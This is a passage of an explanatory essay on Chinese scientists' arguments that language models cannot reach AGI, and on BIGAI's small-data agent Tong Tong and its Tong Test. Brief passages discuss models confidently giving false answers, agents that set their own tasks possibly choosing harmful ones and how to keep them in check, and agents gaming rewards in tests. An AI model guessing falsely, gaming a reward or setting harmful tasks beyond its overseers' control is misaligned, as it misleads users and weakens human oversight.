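If the necessary data did not exist, the argument would become one about whether language models can reach human-level AI at all. Tang Jie raised a version of this worry at AGI-Next. Zhipu's reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check, and he said that these were running out. A person still has to judge whether a web page looks good, for example.

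### Words without a world

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and academician, gave the most careful version of the next objection in his closing address at the same summit. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) includes the address. Zhang traced language models back to the linguist J. R. Firth's idea that a word's meaning lies in the words that most often appear around it.

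This idea makes meaning something a computer can calculate. Suppose that in some collection of text "cup" appears near "coffee", "wash" and "drive" 8, 5 and 0 times, "mug" 7, 6 and 0 times, and "car" 0, 4 and 9 times. Each word is then a point in space, and the cosine of the angle between two words measures how alike they are, with 1 meaning that they point the same way:

cos(cup, mug) = (8×7 + 5×6 + 0×0) / (√89 × √85) ≈ 0.99

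cos(cup, car) = (8×0 + 5×4 + 0×9) / (√89 × √97) ≈ 0.22

Real models learn much denser lists of numbers and adjust them to the sentence, but the principle is similar. Zhang said that with enough data and long enough texts, the space comes close to the real relations between meanings.

Zhang objects that language models only approximate meaning, because Firth's definition is incomplete. Philosophers have seven or eight competing accounts of meaning and no scientific definition. A bigger model still relies on the same approximate definition. Zhang listed five resulting weaknesses: models do not tie words to particular things, lack a grasp of truth and causes, miss what a speaker intends, struggle when a word's sense shifts with the context, and do not act and correct themselves in a closed loop. For instance, the numbers above place "cup" near "mug", but they do not identify which cup on the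 table is full.

Zhu makes the same point by calling a language model a "brain in a vat", which can talk but has no contact with the world it talks about. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's first dean, accepts that scaling will keep working, but says models also need to process information from several senses in real time.

The linguist Yuan Yulin disagrees in *ChatGPT等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (2025). Yuan compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of things but can still work out a good deal about them. Text often describes people using tables or feeling hungry, so a model that has read enough of it can learn how people deal with objects and sensations, and from that form an approximate model of the world. Yuan concludes that language models can lead to AGI even if language is a tool for communication rather than thought.

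Zhang's argument also doesn't rule out that an approximation of meaning is good enough for every task that matters. People have no exact theory of meaning either, and they manage to talk and work. Zhang gives no reason to think the approximation's error will stay above some harmful level. Firth's idea describes only some of today's training. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the reward depends on whether the program works, not on which words usually appear together.

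Zhang seems to accept some of this. Zhang told the summit that models already show some self-reflection, and that the companies' work on images, tools and action was aimed at the right weaknesses. Zhang's own definition of AGI asks for five abilities:

- understanding several kinds of input consistently across time and space;
- learning during use in a controllable way;
- reasoning that others can verify, and planning over long periods;
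- reflection that can be calibrated against the facts;
- strong generalisation from one task to another.

Zhang presented this list as testable, unlike Elon Musk's talk of machines doing over 70 percent of what people do. But the list has no passing scores, so researchers could still disagree about whether a system had met it.

Chinese laboratories disagree about how much modelling the physical world will improve AI. BAAI, once China's main bet on scale, now expects models to move from predicting the next word to predicting what its director, Wang Zhongyuan, calls "the next state of the world" (TMTPost, *China’s BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*). DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said that if a base model has an IQ of 100, adding a world model raises it to 105, not 200, according to OhmyNews' *AGI로 가는 길, 텐센트와 딥시크의 공동노선* (2026). Tencent converts images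 and sound into tokens for a language model, which does the reasoning.

The objection has therefore weakened for work done on a computer, but it still holds for manual work. LeCun pointed out in February 2026 that no robot can do what a cat can. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system that did the desk work of a tax lawyer and a bridge engineer could meet the usual definition without doing any physical work. Zhu's definition includes physical common sense and social understanding, so on the same evidence language models are further from AGI as he defines it.

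### Reasoning, causes and goals

Zhu says large models lack "causal and mathematical reasoning capabilities" and a cognitive architecture, the structure that organises information and decisions in a mind. He compares their progress to climbing Mount Everest to reach the moon, because the climber keeps getting higher but no mountain is high enough. He told Tencent Tech that animals have different cognitive architectures, and that more training never takes an animal's abilities beyond the limits of its architecture.

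The claim about mathematics is now wrong. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November a start-up's research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Neither problem had a known solution for a model to learn from, so Zhu's comparison of scaling to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance does not fit these results.

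These results also make the comparison with animals less convincing. People know that dogs cannot learn algebra because they have seen dogs fail. Nobody has derived a similar limit for a Transformer that can practise, use tools and check its work, and the limit Zhu proposed for mathematics did not hold.

A proof is not a causal inference, though, so the second half of Zhu's claim needs a separate test. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. The lowest is about what tends to go with what, the next about what happens if someone intervenes, and the highest about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose storms come on 20 percent of days, but on 80 percent of days when a barometer's needle drops. Then

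P(storm | needle low) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2,

where "do" means that someone pushes the needle down by hand. A system that only knew which events go together would have no way to tell these two cases apart. Asking whether yesterday's storm would have come if the air pressure had stayed high is a question of the highest kind. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, believes that language models lack this ability. Xu sees them as a technical continuation of David Hume's theory that knowledge comes from associating experiences, with no real power of imagination.

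One reply is that people write about their experiments, so a model can learn from text what happens when someone intervenes. Another is that agents now run experiments themselves. A coding agent that suspects one line of causing a crash can change the line and rerun the program, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

LeCun argues that agents need to predict the consequences of their actions and that language models cannot. That is hard to reconcile with how well agents now handle long tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen months later. An agent that could not predict the effects of its actions could not complete many projects like these.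 But Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of that standard on most of them, and the index provides little evidence about whether agents understand causes outside a computer, such as why a patient's fever has returned.

Zhu also objects that language models have no goals of their own. He thinks a general AI must be able to find its own tasks, which he describes with the Chinese phrase for someone who sees what needs doing (眼里有活儿). A good host who notices spilled tea fetches a cloth without being told, whereas a language model responds only when prompted. Zhu proposes building values into the agent from the start so that it has reasons to act.

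Agents already set many of their own intermediate goals. An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, and Qwen3.8-Max chose its own experiments during Alibaba's self-improvement runs. People still chose the overall aim in both cases, so Zhu is right about the final goals. But this objection rests mostly on Zhu's definition and doesn't show that language models cannot reach AGI, since an engineer who builds only the bridges that clients order is no less intelligent for it.

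Zeng Yi, who leads the brain-inspired laboratory at the Institute of Automation, goes further than Zhu. His team believes people can build AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the brain's structure and the way evolution shaped it. In China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI*, Zeng says AGI is still far off, although massive data and computing power have brought rapid progress. Tang, whom CSET also quotes, thinks AGI can take inspiration from the brain without having to work the same way. The mathematical results support Tang, because systems very unlike a brain produced them. Zeng can answer that he judges AI by its benefit to people, not its ability, but that is a separate question from whether language models can reach AGI.

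### Learning after training

Zheng Qinghua also says that language models suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new makes it worse at what it learned before. For example, suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A sets w to 1, where the error on A is 0. Training on B then moves w to 3, which raises the error on A to 4. Training on both together would set w to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A large network has enough parameters to do both tasks well, but nothing in training on B alone keeps the error on A low.

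Tang said at AGI-Next that Zhipu had trained a 9-billion-parameter model, AutoGLM, on a large amount of data about operating phones and other devices. The model became much better at such tasks, but some of its general language and reasoning ability may have declined. To keep reinforcement learning from making a model too specialized, Zhipu now interrupts it with periods of training on worked examples.

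Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving the parameters unchanged and putting new information in the text the model reads. Tencent's CL-bench test measures how well a model answers from that text without relying on what it already knew. Another option is to retrain the model often on a mixture of old and new data. If retraining became cheap enough to do every night, the difference between a model that learns and one that its developers keep updating would shrink.

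This argument has held up better than the critics' others, and the companies hardly dispute it. Zhang Bo adds that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to settle on the intended goal, which makes learning during use hard to control. The lack of a solution so far is good evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that a language model could never be part of the solution.

### Fluent falsehoods

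Zheng's last complaint is that language models cannot detect their own errors or identify the causes. For example, a model asked where an obscure painter was born may confidently name a plausible but wrong town. Hannas and colleagues think this problem is inherent in neural networks because the networks guess to fill gaps between training examples and, unlike the brain, do not store facts separately from these guesses. They also cite studies in which larger models were more likely to give wrong answers.

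The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to the problem Zheng describes. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. In November 2026 this share was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting. In late October it was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at its highest setting, and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

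These rates are shares of the questions the model didn't get right. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59 percent means about 24 false answers and 16 admissions of ignorance. A rate of 4 percent means one or two false answers.

The low rate for Gemini 4 Argon is evidence against the view that language models must guess when they do not know an answer, since developers can evidently train a model to hold back. The high rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world, shows that greater ability does not by itself prevent guessing. Guessing therefore remains a serious problem for users, but it is now a weak argument about the limits of language models.

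It also matters less where something else can check the answer. Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, certified the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, so any false steps made while finding it are not in the final version. Doctors and judges have no such program, and Zhang's demand for reflection that people can calibrate applies specifically to cases like theirs.

### How CSET gathered the critiques

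CSET published its study in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. Hannas and colleagues first collected public statements by leading scientists. They then searched CSET's database for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models in Chinese or English. This produced 35 papers, and web searches added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert read the remaining 63 and chose 24 as examples of Chinese research on problems that keep large models from becoming general.

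They concluded that an influential part of China's AI community doubts that language models alone can reach general AI, and that the state backs other routes. They worried that American companies had committed entirely to one method. If that method failed, China might gain an advantage, as it had in solar panels after the state invested early. They recommended that the US government fund alternatives and watch Chinese research more closely.

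Hannas and colleagues also suspected a political motive, reasoning that large models are hard to censor because nobody can fully see how they work, and that an AI with built-in values would suit the Party better. Zhu says that people must be able to trust a model's values before they use it in important parts of the economy. CSET goes further than Zhu in suggesting that such an AI would reinforce state ideology.

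The study is a good guide to the arguments but not to how many Chinese scientists accept them. The expert chose the 24 papers because they dealt with weaknesses of language models, so the proportion of sceptics among them is not evidence of the proportion in China. Zhu is an author of at least six. Several others try to improve language models, which people who believe in the technology also do. One paper, by Cheng Bing, describes ChatGPT in its title as opening a big new space for research in economics. Another, on controlling what a model writes, is by Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin and others. Tang and Yang both went on to build some of China's best-known language models.

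The statements have a similar problem, because someone can doubt that language models are enough and still think they are the best place to start. Tang appears among the sceptics because he thinks AI needs a body and that scaling alone doesn't guarantee success. But he also said that scaling "still has a long way to go", and Zhipu has spent the years since then building language models. Yuan Yulin's article shows that Chinese academics outside the companies also defend language models.

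Little about these arguments is specifically Chinese. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who chairs an academic committee at Peking University, supported his doubts by citing the American psychologist Gary Marcus. Outside China, Yann LeCun also calls language models a dead end. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and attribute it to Chinese experts facing the same problems as their foreign colleagues and talking to them. They consider the Chinese state's support for alternatives distinctive, and they have better evidence for that, such as the Beijing city government's call for "new paths" to general AI.

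The critics' technical judgement has proved less accurate. They saw no theoretical reason to expect reasoning to emerge from better prediction, and thought that writing out intermediate steps would improve results without supplying the missing "reasoning engine". Less than two years later, systems built on language models were settling open problems in mathematics. Much of this progress came from training on tasks whose results can be checked, so the critics were partly right that predicting text would not be enough. But developers added this training to language models without having to replace them.

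### Zhu and the struggle over the narrative

Zhu added a strategic argument in a speech at Peking University's Guanghua New Year Forum on 11 January 2025, saying that competition over general AI was also a struggle for global confidence and for control of the narrative (叙事权), the power to decide which story about AI people believe. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reported the speech and an interview for a financial outlet run by China's state news service.

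In Zhu's account, the American story is that AGI depends on big data, computing power and chips, which other countries cannot match. People elsewhere who believe it lose confidence and invest less, while international capital flows to the United States and pays for more research there. The gap then grows, which makes the story seem true. Chinese social media accounts add to the problem by exaggerating America's lead. Zhu wanted China to follow its own course, under the slogan "you do you, and I'll do me" (你打你的、我打我的), and to develop AI that learns from little data.

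This argument holds even if language models can reach AGI, because a country short of advanced chips would still have good reason to look for a method that needs fewer of them. But it also gives Zhu, and anyone else who wants China to escape American control over chips, a reason to hope that the scientific objections are right.

Later that month, DeepSeek's R1 caused American share prices to fall and weakened the belief that China could not compete without more chips. This supported Zhu's view that the American story had made China too pessimistic, but R1 was a large language model, the technology he wanted China to stop chasing.

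Zhu returned to the subject on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The published text of his speech describes language models as statistical pattern-matching tools and says that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington together created the excitement about AGI. He said that recent sharp swings in technology shares confirmed the doubts he had raised in January 2025. Falling share prices can show that investors paid too much, but not that the technology will fail. Zhu himself drew a comparison with the internet bubble of 1999, which burst but left behind the fibre-optic networks and skilled people that, he said, sustained American technological dominance for the next twenty years.

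## The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and its small-data programme

Zhu Songchun proposes an alternative to language models: an agent that learns as a child does and chooses its own tasks. Since he founded BIGAI in 2020, its researchers have described in detail how such an agent should work and how to evaluate it, but they have published far fewer results comparable with those of other laboratories.

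### Zhu and his institute

Zhu was born in 1968 in Ezhou, in central China. He earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002. A year later he shared the Marr Prize, the highest honour in computer vision, for work on breaking images down into visual patterns. By 2020 he had spent 28 years in the United States. *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, reported that he was joining Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university was also planning BIGAI with the Beijing city government, the central government and other universities.

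Zhu helped develop the data-heavy methods he now criticises. At the Lotus Hill Institute in 2005, he created a large collection of labelled images, the first of its kind according to a March 2025 article in the journal *Science* (reproduced in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*). BIGAI and Peking University supported the article, so it is a better guide to Zhu's thinking than to the quality of his results.

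CSET reports that BIGAI's buildings can hold 1,000 staff. The institute had recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at top American and British research universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. Some already knew Zhu, including Fan Lifeng and Huang Siyuan, who had worked in his UCLA centre. BIGAI works so closely with the AI centres at Peking and Tsinghua universities that CSET describes them as amalgamated.

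BIGAI has received national research money as well as backing from the city and the science ministry. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), its paper on how to grade an AGI, acknowledges funding from a national research programme. CSET's summary gives no budget, so it is hard to tell whether the funding is on the scale suggested by Zhu's comparison with "two bombs, one satellite".

### Small data, big task

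Zhu has promoted "small data, big task" since 2010, according to *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, ICLR's summary of a talk he gave at a machine learning conference in 2025. Shortly before BIGAI opened, he and his UCLA group set out the idea at length in *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), with Zhu Yixin as first author and Zhu Songchun as last. They complained that AI researchers were using "big data for small tasks", training a network on a huge number of labelled pictures to do one thing, such as telling cats from dogs. They wanted a single system that could do a wide range of tasks after seeing little training data for them.

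Their argument rests on how much people infer from a picture beyond what it shows. In one of their examples, a person looking at a photograph of a kitchen knows that water is about to come out of a tilted kettle, and that someone stood the ketchup bottle upside down so that gravity would bring the sauce to the opening. A dog in the photograph seems to float, and the viewer concludes that it must be standing on a glass table. Zhu and colleagues call this information, which is not visible in the pixels, "dark", after the dark matter that physicists infer from its effects on what they can observe.

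They divide this hidden knowledge into five kinds:

- functionality, or what an object is good for;
- physics, such as what will fall over;
- intent, or what somebody is trying to do;
- causality, or what brings about a change;
- utility, or what somebody prefers.

Functionality, physics and much of causality make up physical common sense, while intent and utility are more social. Zhu and colleagues expect knowledge of all five to reduce the need for data because it applies to many tasks. Their example is a person making coffee, who uses a single visual system to find the milk, grip the mug and plan the next step, and can finish within a minute.

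Zhu likes to compare language models to parrots, which can mimic many words, and the agents he wants to build to crows, which can achieve their own goals in the real world. To build such agents, he describes an agent by three components, C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, the structure in which the agent reasons, learns and decides. U is a set of functions that represent its skills and its understanding of its surroundings. V is a set of value functions that give it reasons to act. Any agent is then a point in the space defined by these components, and it develops by moving through that space.

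### A cup at the edge of a table

Peng and colleagues give the example of a cup left dangerously close to the edge of a table. Nobody has told the household agent to do anything about it.

One way to get the right behaviour is to train a network on many examples. Suppose engineers want to cover 20 kinds of object, 10 kinds of furniture and 50 positions, which makes 10,000 combinations. With ten labelled scenes for each, they need 100,000 scenes. A good network would need fewer because it could generalise to many combinations missing from its training examples, but it would still only detect objects that are too near an edge, and wiping up spilled milk would require another set of examples.

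BIGAI's kind of agent would instead use its general knowledge, including that unsupported things fall and that hot tea burns. It represents the cup by properties that change over time, such as its position and how full it is, and its value functions penalise somebody getting hurt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimates a 20 percent chance that someone will knock the cup down, and counts the harm as 50. Leaving the cup has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10. Moving it takes effort counted as 1 and cuts the chance of a fall to 1 percent, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5. The agent therefore gives itself the task of moving the cup.

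If the cup is paper and empty, the harm might be only 2. The expected loss is then 0.4 if the agent leaves the cup and 1.02 if it moves it, so it leaves it. The agent needs no new training to handle this case, or a knife in the same place, as long as it can recognise a knife and knows that knives cut.

Engineers can write some of the agent's general knowledge in, and the agent can learn more by practising in a simulated home, which also produces data. "Small data" therefore fairly describes what each new task requires, but not necessarily everything that went into the agent.

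Large language models have also weakened the contrast that Zhu and colleagues drew. They published their paper in April 2020, when most vision systems did one task each. The following month OpenAI published GPT-3, which could do many language tasks when given a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI had trained it on an enormous amount of text, and Zhu can still object that a child learns from far less. But "big data for small tasks" no longer describes his main competitors.

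An agent that sets its own tasks can set harmful ones, so Peng and colleagues want separate safety systems, independent of the agent's values, to restrict what it takes on. At a conference in 2023, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Zhu how people would keep such agents in check. Zhu answered that developers could begin with the agent in something like a cage and gradually expand its abilities and values. He also argued that people could control an agent better if they could represent its cognitive architecture explicitly. That would be an advantage over a language model, whose reasons for an answer are hard to find in its parameters, but a much smaller one if the explicit parts relied on a large neural network for most of their judgements.

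### How the Tong Test would grade an agent

Peng and colleagues propose the Tong test, which places an agent in a simulated home or town to see what it can do and what it chooses to do. The name comes from *tongyong*, the Chinese word for "general".

They define a task T as a change from one set of situations to another:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the simulated world, each fᵢ measures one feature of it, and tᵢ is the value that feature must have. For the cup, f₁ might be its distance from the table's edge, which must increase from 1 centimetre to 30, and f₂ the amount of tea in it, which must stay the same. The curtains can be any colour because the task sets no target for it. A computer can produce new tasks without limit by changing the objects, features and targets.

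Peng and colleagues want endless tasks because they see no number of tasks that would be enough to show a system is general. If 100 are not enough, they argue, there is no reason 101 would be. This argument proves less than it appears to, because the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. They also accept that testers can only try a finite sample. The generator does supply unfamiliar scenes, which makes it harder for developers to prepare an agent for the exact tasks it will face.

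Testers would grade five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels, which the BIGAI team based on milestones in infant development, the judgement of AI experts and the way AI has developed. A sixth scale, for values, runs from survival needs through emotional and social values to the good of a group. A task such as clearing a table might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. An agent's level on each scale is the level of the hardest task it can complete, so it receives six scores.

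The Tong Test's most distinctive feature is that some scenes give the agent no instructions. Testers watch whether it moves a cup, comforts a crying baby or hands sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them. In the simulated homes used to test robots before BIGAI's, people specified the tasks in advance. Ordinary benchmarks usually report the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, tests how well a model classifies images. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, has only a pass or fail result, which depends on the judge.

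Measuring values this way is harder than Peng and colleagues suggest. An agent that leaves the cup where it is may not care about safety, or may not have noticed the cup. An agent that moves it may only have learned that moving cups earns a reward. This is more likely because Peng and colleagues allow developers to train agents in the same kinds of scene that testers use. Testers could ask the agent where the cup is to check whether it had noticed it, and could use dangers it had never met in training to check whether it had only learned what earns a reward.

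The six scales also have 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations of levels, so the results depend heavily on which tasks the testers pick. Peng and colleagues described the platform and the scoring but reported no scores for any agent. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, told Mindplex for *The Tong test for AGI* that standard environments like this one are "useful tools to play with", not definitive measuring devices. He thinks general intelligence is not precise enough to measure like temperature.

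### What Tong Tong has done

Zhu has said that Tong Tong, BIGAI's virtual child, began by learning to pick up and stack toys on a tabletop. Geopolitechs reports that the team then gave it a room to move about in, followed by a three-bedroom flat, a younger brother and other simulated relatives, a kindergarten and finally a town.

The first public version of Tong Tong, from January 2024, straightened a crooked picture and fetched a stool if the frame was too high to reach. When someone spilled milk, it found a towel and wiped the milk up. According to SCMP's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, a BIGAI video also said that Tong Tong "has her own joy, anger and sorrow". Wiping up the milk unasked is what a crow-like agent should do, but it is not evidence that Tong Tong has feelings. *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* (Yan,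 2024) reported that BIGAI had trained the agent with its own operating system and programming language, TongOS and TongPL. BIGAI's *About Us* says TongPL is meant to describe tasks, actions, values and uncertainty in one language.

The institute presented version 2.0 of Tong Tong in March 2025 and version 3.0 on 29 March 2026, both at a government-backed technology forum in Beijing. For 3.0 it built "AI Town", a simulated area of 12 square kilometres with more than 2,000 types of object that the agent can use. World Journal's *中關村論壇閉幕「通通3.0」跨越式升級 發布21項重大科技成果* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Tong Tong had to find a pet cat's owner and walked the streets questioning other simulated characters. BIGAI's engineers said that, without human help, the agent replans when objects move and ranks several jobs by their importance and its own values.

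Fan, now a researcher at BIGAI, said that version 3.0 of Tong Tong can also learn by searching for books and videos. In *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, an article for a state science newspaper, He Liang (2026) reported engineer Wu Yu's claim that the agent's visible reasoning avoids the false statements and contradictions common in large models. Wu cited the agent's design as evidence, rather than a list of questions that Tong Tong cannot answer, which would let outsiders check the claim.

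BIGAI usually summarises Tong Tong's progress as a child's age. Global Times (2025) gave the figures for version 2.0.

| Date | Version or occasion | Age claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | First version | 3 to 4 | SCMP |
| March 2025 | Version 2.0 | 5 to 6, up from 2 to 3 at its debut | Global Times |
| April 2025 | Zhu's conference talk, citing the Tong Test | 3 to 4 | ICLR |
| March 2026 | Version 3.0 | 5 to 6 | He Liang |

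These ages are inconsistent. BIGAI rated the first version at the level of a three- or four-year-old when it came out, but lowered that to a two- or three-year-old when showing the second version's progress. The third version has the same age as the second, although Zhu announced breakthroughs in several kinds of intelligence. Some of the differences may have innocent causes. For example, Zhu may have written a talk summary before version 2.0 was ready. But the Tong Test is supposed to produce six numbers, and none of these announcements included them or explained how BIGAI converted them into an age.

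These results all come from BIGAI's own demonstrations or its own test. They show that Tong Tong can complete some household and social tasks in a world its developers built, but not how often it fails, how much training each task took, or whether it could do the same in somebody else's simulator.

BIGAI has since made a proper comparison easier with *TongSIM* (2025), an open-source simulator with 115 indoor scenes and large urban areas. Its five groups of tests cover navigation, cooperation between agents, moving politely among people, and basic and advanced housework. Agents based on reinforcement learning and on language models that also process images did well on specific tasks but poorly on long plans, difficult spatial reasoning and social norms. That supports Zhu's view that these methods lack something. The paper's conclusions do not give Tong Tong's results on the same tests, which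 are needed to compare his approach with these methods.

### The first AGI agent?

Zhu calls Tong Tong "really the first AGI agent". It cannot meet the usual definition of AGI, because a system with the mind of a six-year-old does not match adults at most cognitive tasks. BIGAI does not claim that Tong Tong does.

Zhu describes AGI as a large mathematical space in which an agent grows step by step. In the Tong Test paper, he and his co-authors require an AGI to handle unlimited tasks, create tasks for itself, share human values, understand causes and act through a real or simulated body. On this view, a young child already has general intelligence, though less than an adult.

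People expect a capable helper to notice a crying baby, and Zhu's definition covers this kind of ability, which test scores often miss. But under this definition, BIGAI can also announce the first AGI years before it has a machine that can do an adult's work. Readers who see "world's first AGI agent" in a headline will probably assume the system has reached human level.

Zhu accuses company founders of using the word AGI to raise funds. The same charge could be made against BIGAI, which has AGI in its name and supported the Science article about its own work. But Zhu had promoted small data for about a decade before the state gave him an institute, which suggests that he did not adopt the idea to get one.

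In July 2026, Zhu spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time since 2019, according to Tencent Tech. He said that intelligence is subjective and comes from within, driven by values that lead an agent to explore and create. In the published text, he calls social intelligence "the next frontier" of AI.

### Social intelligence

In the Tong Test, Peng and colleagues had already separated the physical state of a scene from its social state, which consists of what each agent believes about it. If a father puts the milk in the fridge and leaves the kitchen, and his son then moves it to the table, the father may still be 90 percent sure that it is in the fridge. A helpful agent has to keep track of both where the milk is and where the father thinks it is, or it will not understand why he is looking in the wrong place.

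Tong Tong 3.0's search for the cat's owner was a social task of this kind because the answer depended on what other characters knew. BIGAI also said the agent could recognise people's feelings and intentions and steer a conversation in keeping with its personality. Hannas and colleagues have followed a related effort in Wuhan to simulate a whole society.

The change of emphasis suits an agent meant to live with a family. It also moves BIGAI into an area where language models are strong, because much of social life is conversation and their training text is full of people explaining what others think and want. Social behaviour is also harder to grade than tasks like wiping up milk or getting the cat home, because testers may disagree about whether an agent comforted someone well.

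### What would vindicate Zhu

Some of BIGAI's other work can be compared with other systems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) presents TongGeometry, which combines a neural network with a search through formal geometry. It beat Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and outperformed an average gold medallist on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The organisers of a Beijing round of a national school contest used one of the problems TongGeometry had invented. This is good outside evidence that BIGAI's researchers can build strong systems, though geometry problems require none of the household common sense that Zhu considers essential.

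In March 2026 BIGAI also presented OmniXtreme, a control program that lets humanoid robots do backflips and martial arts kicks, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). It works on real robots, but these movements don't require common sense, such as knowing why a cup should not be left at the edge of a table.

BIGAI has fewer products to show. Huang, who now runs its robotics centre, said in March 2026 that the "Tong Brain", a system that transfers Tong Tong's abilities to robots, would speed up the use of robots in homes, factories, schools and elderly care. These are plans, and Zhu complained in his July speech that AI had not yet reached large-scale use in industry. That complaint applies more to Tong Tong than to language models, which companies such as Alibaba already sell to many customers.

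A convincing test would need tasks that BIGAI had not seen. Outside researchers could build, say, 100 new household problems and give Tong Tong ten examples of each. They could train a rival agent on the same ten and another on 10,000. If Tong Tong did about as well as the agent with 10,000, and kept its advantage on a real robot, Zhu would have strong evidence for small data. The researchers should also check that Tong Tong's value functions or causal model cause the success by switching them off and seeing whether it gets worse.

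They would also have to count the data that went into Tong Tong before the test began. Zhang Chi, who did his doctorate under Zhu and worked at BIGAI until 2025, told Che in an interview, *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, that when ChatGPT came out, people at BIGAI doubted the technology would work for reasoning or robots. Within a few years, he said, every team had based its work on Transformers. Zhang still agrees with Zhu that scaling up data is not the whole of AI, but calls it "the only method that works" across the field.

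Zhang did not say what is inside Tong Tong. If its conversation and common sense come from a model trained on trillions of words, the system would not be a small-data one, even with ten examples per task. A good result would then show that values and practice in a simulated home are useful additions to a language model. Tang Jie, who also thinks AI needs a body, could readily accept that.

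## Brain-inspired and embodied research in the Academy of Sciences and Wuhan

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences look to the brain itself, whereas Zhu Songchun bases his idea of general intelligence on how a child behaves. The Academy began a project to map the circuits behind perception, learning and memory, then added AI to it and set up a joint centre for brain science and AI (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2016). According to CSET, the centre brought together 39 institutes by 2023, and the Institute of Automation was one of its two main supporters.

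### Copying, borrowing and connecting

Chinese writers use the word *leinao* (类脑, "brain-like") for work with different aims. Some researchers want to copy the brain's structure in a machine, neuron by neuron. If they succeeded, the result would be an AGI almost by definition, since a faithful copy of a human brain should be able to do what the brain does.

Other researchers only want to borrow principles from the brain. In 2016, Yu Shan of the Institute of Automation defined brain-like computing as using the brain's basic rules of information processing to fundamentally change computer hardware and software. He counted the deep neural network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as brain-like, but not the program's use of a huge number of simulated games to look ahead. Every large language model is brain-inspired by this loose standard, and research that borrows from the brain may produce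 only a cheaper chatbot.

Other researchers want to connect living brains to machines. Wu Zhaohui, now a vice-president of the Academy, said in a 2021 speech quoted by Hannas and colleagues that fusing brain and machine intelligence was a new form of future AI. This could make a person more capable, but it would not produce a machine that matches people on its own. CSET found 4,078 papers by Chinese authors on brain-computer interfaces, but only a few were specifically about AGI.

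### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary artificial network, each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The units of a spiking neural network instead send brief, identical pulses, called spikes, and stay silent the rest of the time. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, describe the most common simple version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. If the neuron goes back to zero after each spike, its rule is

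v(t+1) = λ(1 − s(t))v(t) + x(t+1)

Here v is the neuron's accumulated charge, x is the new input, and λ is the share of the charge left after leakage. The neuron fires when v reaches a threshold, and s is 1 if it has just fired and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 1, half the charge leaks away at each step, and the input is always 0.6. The charge rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, then the neuron fires and resets, so it spikes once every three steps. If the input is 0.4, the charge rises towards 0.8 and never reaches the threshold. The timing of the spikes therefore depends on the strength of the signal, and signals that are too weak produce no spikes.

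The main benefit researchers hope for is lower energy use. For example, an ordinary unit with 1,000 inputs does 1,000 multiplications. If only 100 of those inputs spike at a given moment, a spiking unit just has to add up 100 weights, and suitable hardware can leave the rest of the circuit idle.

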